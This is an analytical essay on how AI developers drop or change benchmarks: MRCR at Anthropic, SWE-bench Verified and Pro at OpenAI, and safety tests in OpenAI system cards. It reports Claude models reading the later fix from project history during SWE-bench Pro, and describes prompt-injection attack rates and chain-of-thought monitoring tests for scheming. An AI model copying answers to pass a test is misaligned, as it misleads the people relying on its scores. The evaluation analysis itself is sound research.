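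The detailed GraphWalks scores in the Opus 4.8 card do show that Opus 4.7 had not become worse at long texts in general.

| GraphWalks measure (F1) | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256K | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| BFS, 1M | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256K | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on three of the four measures. Each measure has only 100 problems, so the small loss on parents at 256K and the eight-point gain at 1M could easily be chance. The two BFS gains are less likely to be. Opus 4.7 could evidently still find exact strings in a long text, and it had become better at following chains of links. It probably lost a narrower ability, such as telling similar passages apart by their order. This supports Cherny's view that a low MRCR score need not mean poor long-context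 work overall. But GraphWalks can't replace MRCR, because scores on the two tests moved in opposite directions between the same two models.

GraphWalks has practical drawbacks as a replacement. Anthropic notes that outsiders can't reproduce the 1M results through its public service, because the problems exceed the service's limit of one million tokens. Some of the longest MRCR prompts exceed it too, but when Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on only the prompts that fit, the score changed by no more than one point. Claude's GraphWalks scores also may not be directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, which come from OpenAI's own announcement. If OpenAI used the original scoring formula, GPT-5.5 got zero for correct empty answers that earned Claude full marks.

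Cherny did not cite saturation as a reason, and it would have been hard to argue. Opus 4.6 was still more than 20 points short of a perfect score on MRCR at 1M, and the scores of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 differed widely at 256K. On GraphWalks, by contrast, Opus 4.8 has already reached 99.3% on one of the four measures.

### Whether Opus 4.7 lost its thinking budget

Cherny's reasons concern how much the test matters and don't explain why the score fell. thezvi's understanding is that it fell because Opus 4.6 had earned its high score with a very large thinking budget, an option Opus 4.7 lacks.

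A thinking budget is the number of tokens a model may use to think before it answers. In the MRCR scores usually quoted, Opus 4.6 had a fixed budget of 64,000 tokens. Opus 4.7 has only adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to think about each task and the user can only raise or lower a general effort setting. If this change caused the fall, Opus 4.7 might be as capable as Opus 4.6 and have scored lower only because it did less thinking.

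Opus 4.6 could use either method, however, and Anthropic had tested both.

| Model and thinking method | MRCR, 256K | MRCR, 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, fixed budget of 64,000 tokens | 91.9 | 78.3 |
| Opus 4.6, adaptive thinking at maximum effort | 93.0 | 76.0 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 59.2 | 32.2 |

Opus 4.6 scored almost the same with adaptive thinking as with a fixed budget, slightly higher at 256K and slightly lower at 1M. So removing the fixed budget can't by itself account for a fall of more than 30 points. If Anthropic had compared the two models at maximum effort, the fall at 256K would have been 33.8 points instead of 32.7.

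A weaker form of the explanation is still possible. "Maximum effort" is a setting, not a fixed amount of work, so Opus 4.7 may spend far fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 did on this kind of prompt. The cards don't include thinking-token counts for MRCR, so outsiders can't rule this out. Anthropic said in its announcement that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort levels, particularly in the later turns of agentic work, but an MRCR problem needs only one reply. The GraphWalks results are some evidence against this explanation. A shortage of thinking would have to lower scores on MRCR but not on GraphWalks's BFS problems, which need more working and on which Opus 4.7 improved.

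Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Anthropic changed it for Opus 4.7, and the same text can now take up to 35% more tokens. A prompt of 256,000 tokens could become one of about 346,000, which is still well within the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 had scored 76% or more on much longer prompts. The new tokenizer may have lowered scores more at 1M, where it would make more prompts exceed one million tokens, but it can't plausibly explain most of the fall at 256K.

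Refusals are a third possible explanation. thezvi quotes Lech Mazur, who runs his own benchmarks, as finding that Opus 4.7 refused more than half of the word puzzles in one of them. Even on the puzzles it answered, it scored lower than Opus 4.6 (90.9% against 94.7%). If Opus 4.7 also refused some MRCR prompts, its average would drop sharply. But GraphWalks looks at least as much like a pointless puzzle as MRCR does, and Opus 4.7 still improved on it.

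The cause remains unknown, but the regression was probably real. An outside group could settle much of this by running both models under identical settings and recording how many tokens each used for thinking. The problems are public, and a site called Context Arena already runs MRCR on models from several companies. Anthropic took most of its competitors' scores for the Opus 4.6 card from that site. For GPT-5.2 at 256K, Context Arena measured 63.9% and OpenAI measured 70.0%, so a change of tester can shift a score by about six points, which is less than a fifth of the fall for Opus 4.7.

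### Candour and timing

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the MRCR score. It had left MRCR out of the Mythos Preview card and could have done so again, but it printed the regression at both lengths, beside the much higher scores of Opus 4.6. It also practised overlap reporting, publishing results from the old and new tests together, for old and new models, before dropping the old test. Without those figures, nobody outside the company could have seen that the two tests gave conflicting results. GraphWalks came from a competitor, and Anthropic had already reported it alongside MRCR in February, so it was not a more flattering test that Anthropic invented after the fact.

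But MRCR had just as many distractors in February, when Anthropic used it to show that Opus 4.6 led the field. If the company already considered the test unrealistic, it should have said so in the Opus 4.6 card. A warning beside a winning score would have been far more convincing than Cherny's public criticism, which came only when the score fell. His description of a slow phase-out is also hard to reconcile with the dates, since the first card without an MRCR result came just two months after the Opus 4.6 card.

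The Mythos Preview card is the best evidence for Cherny's account, because it shows that Anthropic had dropped MRCR before anyone outside the company knew how Opus 4.7 had done. But Anthropic may still have seen bad results before making that decision. It had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, and may well have had MRCR scores for both models by April. Publishing Mythos Preview's score would help settle the question. A good score would make Cherny's explanation much more credible, because Anthropic would have left out a favorable result on principle, while a bad one would make the omission look like ordinary selective reporting.

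On balance, Cherny's second reason justifies making GraphWalks the main long-context test, but not dropping MRCR from the next Opus card, six weeks after a fall of this size. Opus 4.8's large gains on GraphWalks don't show that its MRCR score recovered, because Opus 4.7 also made large gains on BFS while its MRCR score collapsed. An MRCR score near 90% for Opus 4.8 would have shown that Anthropic had fixed the problem, while one near 60% would have given some customers a reason to stay with Opus 4.6. Without a published score, customers who need a model to tell one draft from another in a very long file have to run the test themselves.

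## Withdrawing a test after auditing its tasks: OpenAI and SWE-bench

Anthropic explained its move away from MRCR in a few replies on X. OpenAI gave much fuller reasons when it stopped endorsing two programming tests in 2026. In February it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had assembled itself, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. In July it retracted that recommendation. Both times, a competitor held the top score, and OpenAI published an audit in which software engineers had reviewed suspect tasks one by one.

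### How SWE-bench grades a fix

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In each case someone reported a problem and a programmer later fixed it. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the problem.

The project's own automated tests then grade the result. Some fail on the old code and pass once the programmer's fix (the "gold patch") is applied. Others pass both before and after the fix, and show whether a change has broken something else. The model doesn't see any of these tests, and it gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

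This kind of grading takes little effort and is consistent, but the programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for other correct solutions. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three people on each, and found many of them unfair. It kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified, which it presented as a more reliable measure of coding ability.

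### The February audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). OpenAI wrote that these flaws made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human.

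In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. One task, from the code checker pylint, is to add support for Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so an otherwise correct solution fails if it uses another name. In 26 more, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't part of the task. For example, a programmer working on the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three reported problems at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

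These examples are convincing, and anyone can check them because the tasks are public. But the 59.4% applies only to tasks that a good model kept failing, and broken tasks are bound to be overrepresented among those. The 82 broken tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 tasks.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI also argued that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task does not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. The release notes for that version describe the parameter, so an experienced Django developer might have known about it too.

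To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task description, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it shouldn't have known. A judge model rated how much the other model revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

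Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced a corrected rule for Django usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact new condition in another Django fix after seeing a fragment of the task description. The Claude example is weaker than OpenAI suggests. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the programmer deleted those lines in the fix, so they are in the old code that every model receives with the task. GPT-5's question had also already described what the fix did. Claude had evidently memorised part of Astropy, which is less damaging than memorising the answer.

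OpenAI showed that models can recall some solutions when persistently questioned by another model that already has the answers. It did not show how many points memory adds to an ordinary score, or publish how many tasks each model remembered. It also wrote that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but gave no figure. Researchers can measure this effect. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older coding tests by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found performance gaps of 32 to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the training data.

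OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. Its evidence supports only the narrower claim that a lead of a few points near the top of the leaderboard means little. Anthropic's scores rose on both tests after OpenAI's announcement. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, they went from 80.9% to 88.6% on Verified and from about 52% to 69.2% on Pro. Verified may therefore still have tracked real progress, though memorisation could have raised both scores.

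### The July audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February mainly because it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than in Verified, and no model could produce a complete gold patch. But OpenAI had not yet audited Pro's tasks as it had audited Verified's. This was surprising, because Scale had also built Pro from the history of GitHub projects.

Scale had tried to prevent the faults that OpenAI found in Verified. According to the benchmark's official page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts rewrote each task as a problem statement with a list of requirements, and added details of the expected interface where necessary. They also checked whether the tests were relevant and gave stable results. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale's researchers say that a professional engineer removed ambiguous tests and confirmed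 that every problem was solvable. The tasks are larger than Verified's, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on 8 July, covers the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and searched the code for conventions that might settle an ambiguity, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and their reviews classified 249 as broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

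Many of the faults, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements, had also appeared in Verified. Some task descriptions were also misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, where the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

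The engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the filter's analysis. But OpenAI doesn't mention giving them any unflagged tasks for comparison, so outsiders can't tell how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken. "Not broken" wasn't their most common label for any of the 286 tasks, which could mean the filter was excellent or that the engineers were quick to find fault. OpenAI also doesn't explain why it counted only 249 of the 286 as broken, given those labels.

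### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If all 82 flawed tasks in Verified were impossible, a model could legitimately solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The best score in February was just below that, so models seemed to have reached the limit. Three months later, Anthropic reported 88.6% for Opus 4.8, which is 443 tasks. Even if Opus 4.8 solved all 418 other tasks, it must have passed at least 25 of the flawed ones.

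The same calculation gives a more striking result for Pro, on which Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks.

| Audit result | Tasks not judged flawed | Highest score without flawed tasks | Flawed tasks the model must have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, 82 flawed | 418 of 500 | 83.6% | At least 25 (Opus 4.8) |
| Pro, 200 broken (agent-assisted review) | 531 of 731 | 72.6% | At least 56 (Mythos 5) |
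| Pro, 249 broken (engineers) | 482 of 731 | 65.9% | At least 105 (Mythos 5) |

Lenient tests explain part of the excess on Pro, because a task whose tests check too little counts as broken but is easy to pass. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69, and the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%, or about 30. Counting these tasks as passable raises the ceiling to 75.4% on the engineers' figures and 76.7% on the agents'. Mythos 5 must still have passed at least 36 or so of the other broken tasks on the engineers' figures, or about 26 on the agents'.

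Some flawed tasks can probably still be solved. If a project names its functions in a regular way, a model may guess the name that the tests expect. When a description has two reasonable readings, some honest attempts will choose the right one. GPT-5.2's 31 successes on Verified showed that models could get past such flaws somehow. If those 31 tasks were among the 82, adding them to the 418 gives a maximum score of 89.8%, and the Opus 4.8 score is below that.

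Memorization can help models on the same tasks. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.2's successes to memorization, though it published the reasoning for only one of them. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI has since added an asterisk to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score because "labs have noted evidence of memorization", and that Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 scores that its screens had flagged problems in both tests.

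On Pro, a model could also look up the answer, because the standard test environment contained the project's full history, including the later fix. Datacurve, a start-up that audited Pro in May, found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had read the fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. These attempts made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never read the fix.

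The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has evidence, for one model, Opus 4.6, that Anthropic's lead on Pro did not come from copied answers. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS hid the project history and blocked access to GitHub. Opus 4.6 then scored 56.7%, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had published. The comparison is not exact, because CAIS used different software around the model and warns that its fixes may be incomplete. The test also didn't cover the later Claude models that scored about 80%. Other testers had already taken similar precautions on Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says the group removes the later history and cuts off network access before it runs the test.

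OpenAI could help settle how much each explanation contributes by publishing its verdict on every task, but Ganhotra points out that it didn't do so for either audit. Outsiders need those verdicts to see which flawed tasks each model passed, recalculate the scores without them, and tell whether the ranking would change. On Pro, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 113 tasks, fewer than half of the 249 that the engineers called broken, so the broken tasks could account for the whole gap or none of it.

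### What an audit of failed tasks can miss

Looking at the tasks that a model fails is an efficient way to find tests that reject good work, but not tests that accept bad work, because a model usually passes those. OpenAI's audit of Verified would also have missed any unfair task that o3 solved every time from memory, although memorised answers were one of the company's main concerns.

The filter for Pro was broader and found some lenient tests. But the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks it left unflagged, so OpenAI's estimate of 30% could be too low if the filter missed many faults. The estimate could also be too high if the reviewers were too strict.

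Datacurve avoided this problem by choosing 30 tasks from Pro at random. It had ten model configurations attempt each task three times and used a language model to judge whether the resulting code worked. Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. One agent put some logic directly where the program needed it, a valid choice, but failed because the tests tried to import a separate function from the original fix.

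Datacurve published these results while launching its own test, DeepSWE, so it had an obvious interest in making Pro look bad. It reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. The sample was also small, and if the errors were concentrated in a few tasks, the 24% could have a standard error of nearly 8 points. The verdicts came from a language model and need checking too. Datacurve did release its data and the models' attempts for others to check. Its results can't confirm OpenAI's 30%, which is a share of tasks rather than attempts, but Datacurve reported the same kinds of fault six weeks before OpenAI's audit appeared.

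### Who was ahead at the time

When OpenAI told the industry in February to move from Verified to Pro, it was slightly behind on Verified and, by published scores, slightly ahead on Pro. The 80.9% on Verified belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 about a point behind. AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a page that tracks scores on Pro, lists 55.6% for GPT-5.2 and 56.4% for GPT-5.2 Codex, against 52% for Opus 4.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

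These leads were small, and each company had measured its own model. The choice of software was enough to reverse the order of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The companies reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Opus 4.6, but CAIS got 50.5% and 56.7% when it ran the models under a uniform set-up.

By July, OpenAI was well behind on Pro. It had reported 58.6% for GPT-5.5 in April, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% in May. OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July and launched GPT-5.6 Sol the next day, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), includes both Pro and DeepSWE.

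| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 59.4% | 64.6% | 69.2% | 80.0% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 67.0% | 72.7% | 59.0% | 69.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Fable 5 by 15 points on Pro and led it by 3 on DeepSWE. In the text of the announcement, OpenAI called the DeepSWE result state of the art and didn't mention Pro. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so a single score near 70% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the 3-point lead could be due to chance.

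Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, relayed immediate accusations that OpenAI had rejected Pro because SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken GPT-5.5 on it. That explanation doesn't fit the dates. Latent Space's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, first Opus-class model post Cursor acquisition* (2026) places Grok's launch on 8 July, the day of the retraction. By then OpenAI had collected 1,430 reviews, five engineers' opinions on each of 286 tasks, which it could hardly have done in a day. Anthropic's lead is a more plausible motive because it was already weeks old. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview before the launch, so it probably knew how the new model compared.

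No public score shows an OpenAI model doing worse than its predecessor before either withdrawal. OpenAI's best published score on Verified had risen from 74.9% for GPT-5 to about 80% for GPT-5.2, though it may have tested later models without publishing the results. On Pro, its main models had scored 55.6%, 57.7%, 58.6% and then 64.6%. OpenAI was trailing a rival on each test when it withdrew it, and its progress on Pro had been slow until GPT-5.6.

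OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of Pro but not yet retired it, and it kept the test in the GPT-5.6 table, with Anthropic's much higher scores beside its own. If it had wanted only to hide a bad comparison, it could have left out the row. The flaws it found are real whatever its motives were. Still, both announcements suited OpenAI's position at the time, which may help explain why it recommended Pro before auditing it and published the audit the day before a launch.

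### Artificial Analysis drops Pro first

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, provides the best evidence that Pro's problems were real and not just an excuse by OpenAI. In mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI's retraction, it replaced a hard subset of Pro in its Coding Agent Index with DeepSWE because some models had copied solutions from the project history. This objection differs from OpenAI's, whose four categories of flaw don't include copying.

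The Decoder reports that after the change, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Opus 4.8, which had 73. Fable 5 came first with 77. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the Pro subset, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The index averages three tests, so replacing a 31 with a 64 adds 11 points, which accounts for the whole rise.

The low score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.5 was bad at the work. Picking a benchmark's hardest tasks also tends to pick its broken ones, as happened on Verified when tasks were chosen because o3 failed them. Copying could also have widened the gap, since Datacurve had caught Claude models doing it but never GPT-5.5. Either way, OpenAI benefited from an outside company's decision to drop Pro, which came before OpenAI announced its own.

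DeepSWE was a reasonable replacement. Epoch AI describes its tasks as newly written, with hand-written graders that check what the program does, not how the programmer built it. But *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside review, found a reference solution that failed its own test. The review checked one of the 113 tasks for originality, and that one passed. Results also depend on who runs the test. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Grok 4.5 scored 62% on version 1.0 when the model's developer ran the test and 53% on version 1.1 in a neutral set-up. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in October, after about four months, with FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the change.

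### Scale's response and continued use

Scale has not answered the audit on the benchmark's official page, which in October still described 731 public tasks and the human checks behind them. Scale has repaired the test before. In February it removed some unit tests that were out of date or that it had never meant to include, according to the notes in the *SWE-Bench Pro* code repository. One kind of removed test required the year to be 2025. OpenAI's verdicts on individual tasks would make a larger repair much easier.

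Scale could also help show whether models have memorised answers. Besides the public tasks, it has 276 tasks from start-ups' private code, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. When the test was new, Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. The private tasks may be harder. But if a model that scores 80% on the public tasks did far worse on the private ones, and older models showed a much smaller gap, memorisation would be a likely reason.

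Other developers kept using both tests. Anthropic reported Verified and Pro scores for Opus 4.8 three months after OpenAI asked the industry to abandon Verified. SpaceXAI published a Pro score of 64.7% for Grok 4.5 on the day of the retraction. CAIS had moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro because it wanted a harder test. Readers can therefore follow Anthropic's progress on Verified through 2026, but OpenAI provides no comparable scores for its newer models.

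OpenAI has meanwhile begun to report results on its own coding tests. *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists a score of 73.1% for the new model on Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, and gives no scores for competitors. A private test is harder for models to memorise, but outsiders can't audit Expert-SWE the way OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks Scale had published.

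## Merging, hardening and dropping tests in safety reports

Outsiders could check OpenAI's complaints about SWE-bench Verified because its tasks are public. Developers keep most of their safety tests private, so outsiders can track these only by comparing successive system cards. OpenAI's 2026 cards are useful for this because they repeat many tests on models released a few months apart. OpenAI once announced that it was dropping two tests on which a new model had done badly. Many other bad scores stayed in the tables, but some became hard to follow because OpenAI merged categories, revised old figures or left out a row.

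### Harder tests for disallowed content

OpenAI tests how its models respond to requests for material that its policies forbid, such as hateful or sexual content, and reports the percentage of responses that comply with those policies. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its Standard set of requests had become relatively saturated and that it planned to stop publishing the results soon. The card also described the set's harder replacement, Production Benchmarks, which uses long conversations that resemble real use. The 2026 cards report only the new set.

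Nothing in these cards suggests that a poor result prompted the change, which made regressions easier to see. OpenAI built the new set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores from 58.5% to 100%.

OpenAI replaced its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, in much the same way. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it replaced an older benchmark with a test in which attackers adapt over several turns, and it also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new test. OpenAI was more cautious still with HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions. It wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that the original version was approaching a noise ceiling and recommended a newer one for clinicians, but it kept reporting every version for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

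### Merged and renamed categories

OpenAI made two changes to the Production Benchmarks in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It merged "harassment" with "hate" because the two overlapped, and renamed "violence" to "gore", which it described as a change of name only. The table gives the scores of four Instant models, listed by version number, in four of the eight categories. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant.

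| Category (% of responses within policy) | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3* |
| Sexual | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6* |
| Sexual, involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |

The fall in the gore score was still visible under the new name. It is the largest fall in the table, and OpenAI marked and discussed it. OpenAI also explained that it tests the model without the filters that protect users in practice, including one for graphic erotic content.

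OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to its predecessor in the other six categories, meaning that McNemar's test found no significant difference. That is a weak sense of "comparable". The score for hate fell by 7.7 points, more than the 5.1 points that counted as significant for sexual content, and scores fell in six of the eight categories. OpenAI also tests each model only against the one before it. The score for sexual content involving minors has dropped at every release, by 11 points in total, but has no asterisk in this card.

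Earlier cards add to the confusion. GPT-5.3 Instant's own card gave it 78.1% on graphic violence and GPT-5.2 Instant 85.2%. Two months later, the scores under "gore" were 86.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 76.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, so the older model had gone from seven points ahead to ten behind. OpenAI warns that it uses the latest version of each older model and that results vary. If this is the same test under a new name, as it appears to be, the revision was as large as many of the regressions the test is supposed to detect. The revision made GPT-5.5 Instant look worse by comparison, because it is 16 points below GPT-5.3 Instant's revised score but only 8 below the original one.

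The merger obscured more of the record for OpenAI's reasoning models. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still had separate rows for harassment and hate. GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% on harassment. On hate it scored 86.8%, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI explained in a footnote that the low hate score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. In July, the GPT-5.6 card listed GPT-5.5 at 100% in the merged row.

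For the three older models, however, the merged row repeats their old scores for hate alone (80.8%, 92.7% and 94.3%). Their harassment scores were lower, at 70.6%, 81.0% and 79.0%. Either the merged test is essentially the old hate test, or the row mixes results from two tests. Either way, readers can no longer tell whether OpenAI's models still mishandle about a fifth of the old harassment prompts.

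Some of the alarming drops in these tables involve very few prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 92.5% on extremism, where GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 100%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but every extremism score in these tables matches a whole number of prompts out of 53, so there are probably 53. If so, GPT-5.5 failed four, and chance alone would put all four failures on the same model with a probability of 0.125, so OpenAI was right not to call the drop significant. But on a test this small, a model whose predecessor scored 100% would have to fail six prompts, an 11-point drop, before the result became significant.

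The gore scores in the GPT-5.6 card are also consistent with a test of 65 prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, scored 70.8%, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5.5. On a test of that size, Sol's net loss is only six prompts, but the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, lost 13 and 14. OpenAI named gore as the exception to its finding that the new models performed similarly to earlier ones.

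### Prompt injection across four cards

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will obey them. One of OpenAI's tests covers attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Another covers attacks through function calls, in which a model uses a program and reads its output.

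| System card (2026) | Connectors | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March | 99.8%, as listed in the April card | "regressed slightly" |
| GPT-5.5, April | 96.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6, July | Sol 100%; GPT-5.5 revised to 100% | Sol 91.0% on a harder version that adds search; GPT-5.5 blank |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Withdrawn as saturated | Withdrawn as saturated |

GPT-5.5 failed on 3.7% of the connector attacks, about 18 times the rate for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI printed the two scores side by side but did not comment on the decline. thezvi's review of the card, *GPT 5.5*, called the analysis inadequate and added that GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 99.8% was too high for a realistic test. OpenAI had given a better reason for doubt in March, when it warned in the GPT-5.4 card that both tests came from the same data it used for training, so they did not measure resistance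 to new kinds of attack. A model could do worse on familiar attacks and still be no worse in practice. The April card omits this caveat, which would have helped readers interpret the decline.

The regression no longer appeared in the GPT-5.6 card in July. OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 100% on connectors, up from 96.3%, and left the scores of the three older models unchanged. The card does not mention the earlier GPT-5.5 score or explain the change, though it has a general note that comparison values come from recent snapshots of earlier models. OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.5 after launch or corrected a fault in the test.

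The reported results for the function-calling test have a bigger gap. GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse on it than its predecessor, and OpenAI left the test out of the next card without comment. When a harder version appeared in July, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking had scores of 42.3%, 56.8% and 69.7%, but the cell for GPT-5.5 was blank. These cards therefore contain no score for GPT-5.5 on either version, and they don't show whether OpenAI tested it.

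In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced that the company was dropping both tests because recent models had saturated them. That was clearly true of connectors, where all three GPT-5.6 models had scored at least 99.9%. The claim is less convincing for search and function calling, where the best published score was 94.6% and Sol still failed on 9% of attacks. GPT-6 Astra may have scored close to 100%, which would support OpenAI's reason, but OpenAI did not publish the score.

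The replacement is a set of attacks by GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI handled the transition well by adding GPT-Red results for the GPT-5.6 models to their card on 3 August, a month before it released Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of the indirect attacks, which are hidden in material from a tool, succeeded against Sol. This matches the 96.23% resistance that OpenAI reported for Sol in September, alongside 99.79% for Astra.

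GPT-Red has two weaknesses as a test. OpenAI also uses it in training, so Astra had been trained against a similar attacker, and a score of 99.79% leaves almost no room to show further progress. An outside test by the security company Gray Swan is more informative, and it shows that Astra's improvement doesn't depend only on OpenAI's choice of test. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated success rate of 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on.

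### Two monitoring tests dropped after a bad result

The clearest case of OpenAI withdrawing tests after a bad score concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI measures how well a second AI model, the monitor, can detect misbehaviour or hidden influences by reading this reasoning. The score depends on the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every real case but still score zero.

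GPT-5.4 Thinking did substantially worse on two groups of tests than GPT-5 Thinking, which is three releases older. OpenAI traced the declines to tests called Anti-Scheming and Memory. Across the whole suite, GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking.

OpenAI examined individual results and concluded that much of the decline probably came from flaws in the tests. In Memory, the prompt contains a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced the answer. The monitor often flagged reasoning that openly used the hint, but a separate grader judged that the final answer had not changed, so the result counted as a false alarm. In Anti-Scheming, the monitor looked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the grader looked for one particular failure. OpenAI said it would drop both tests from future cards until it had better versions.

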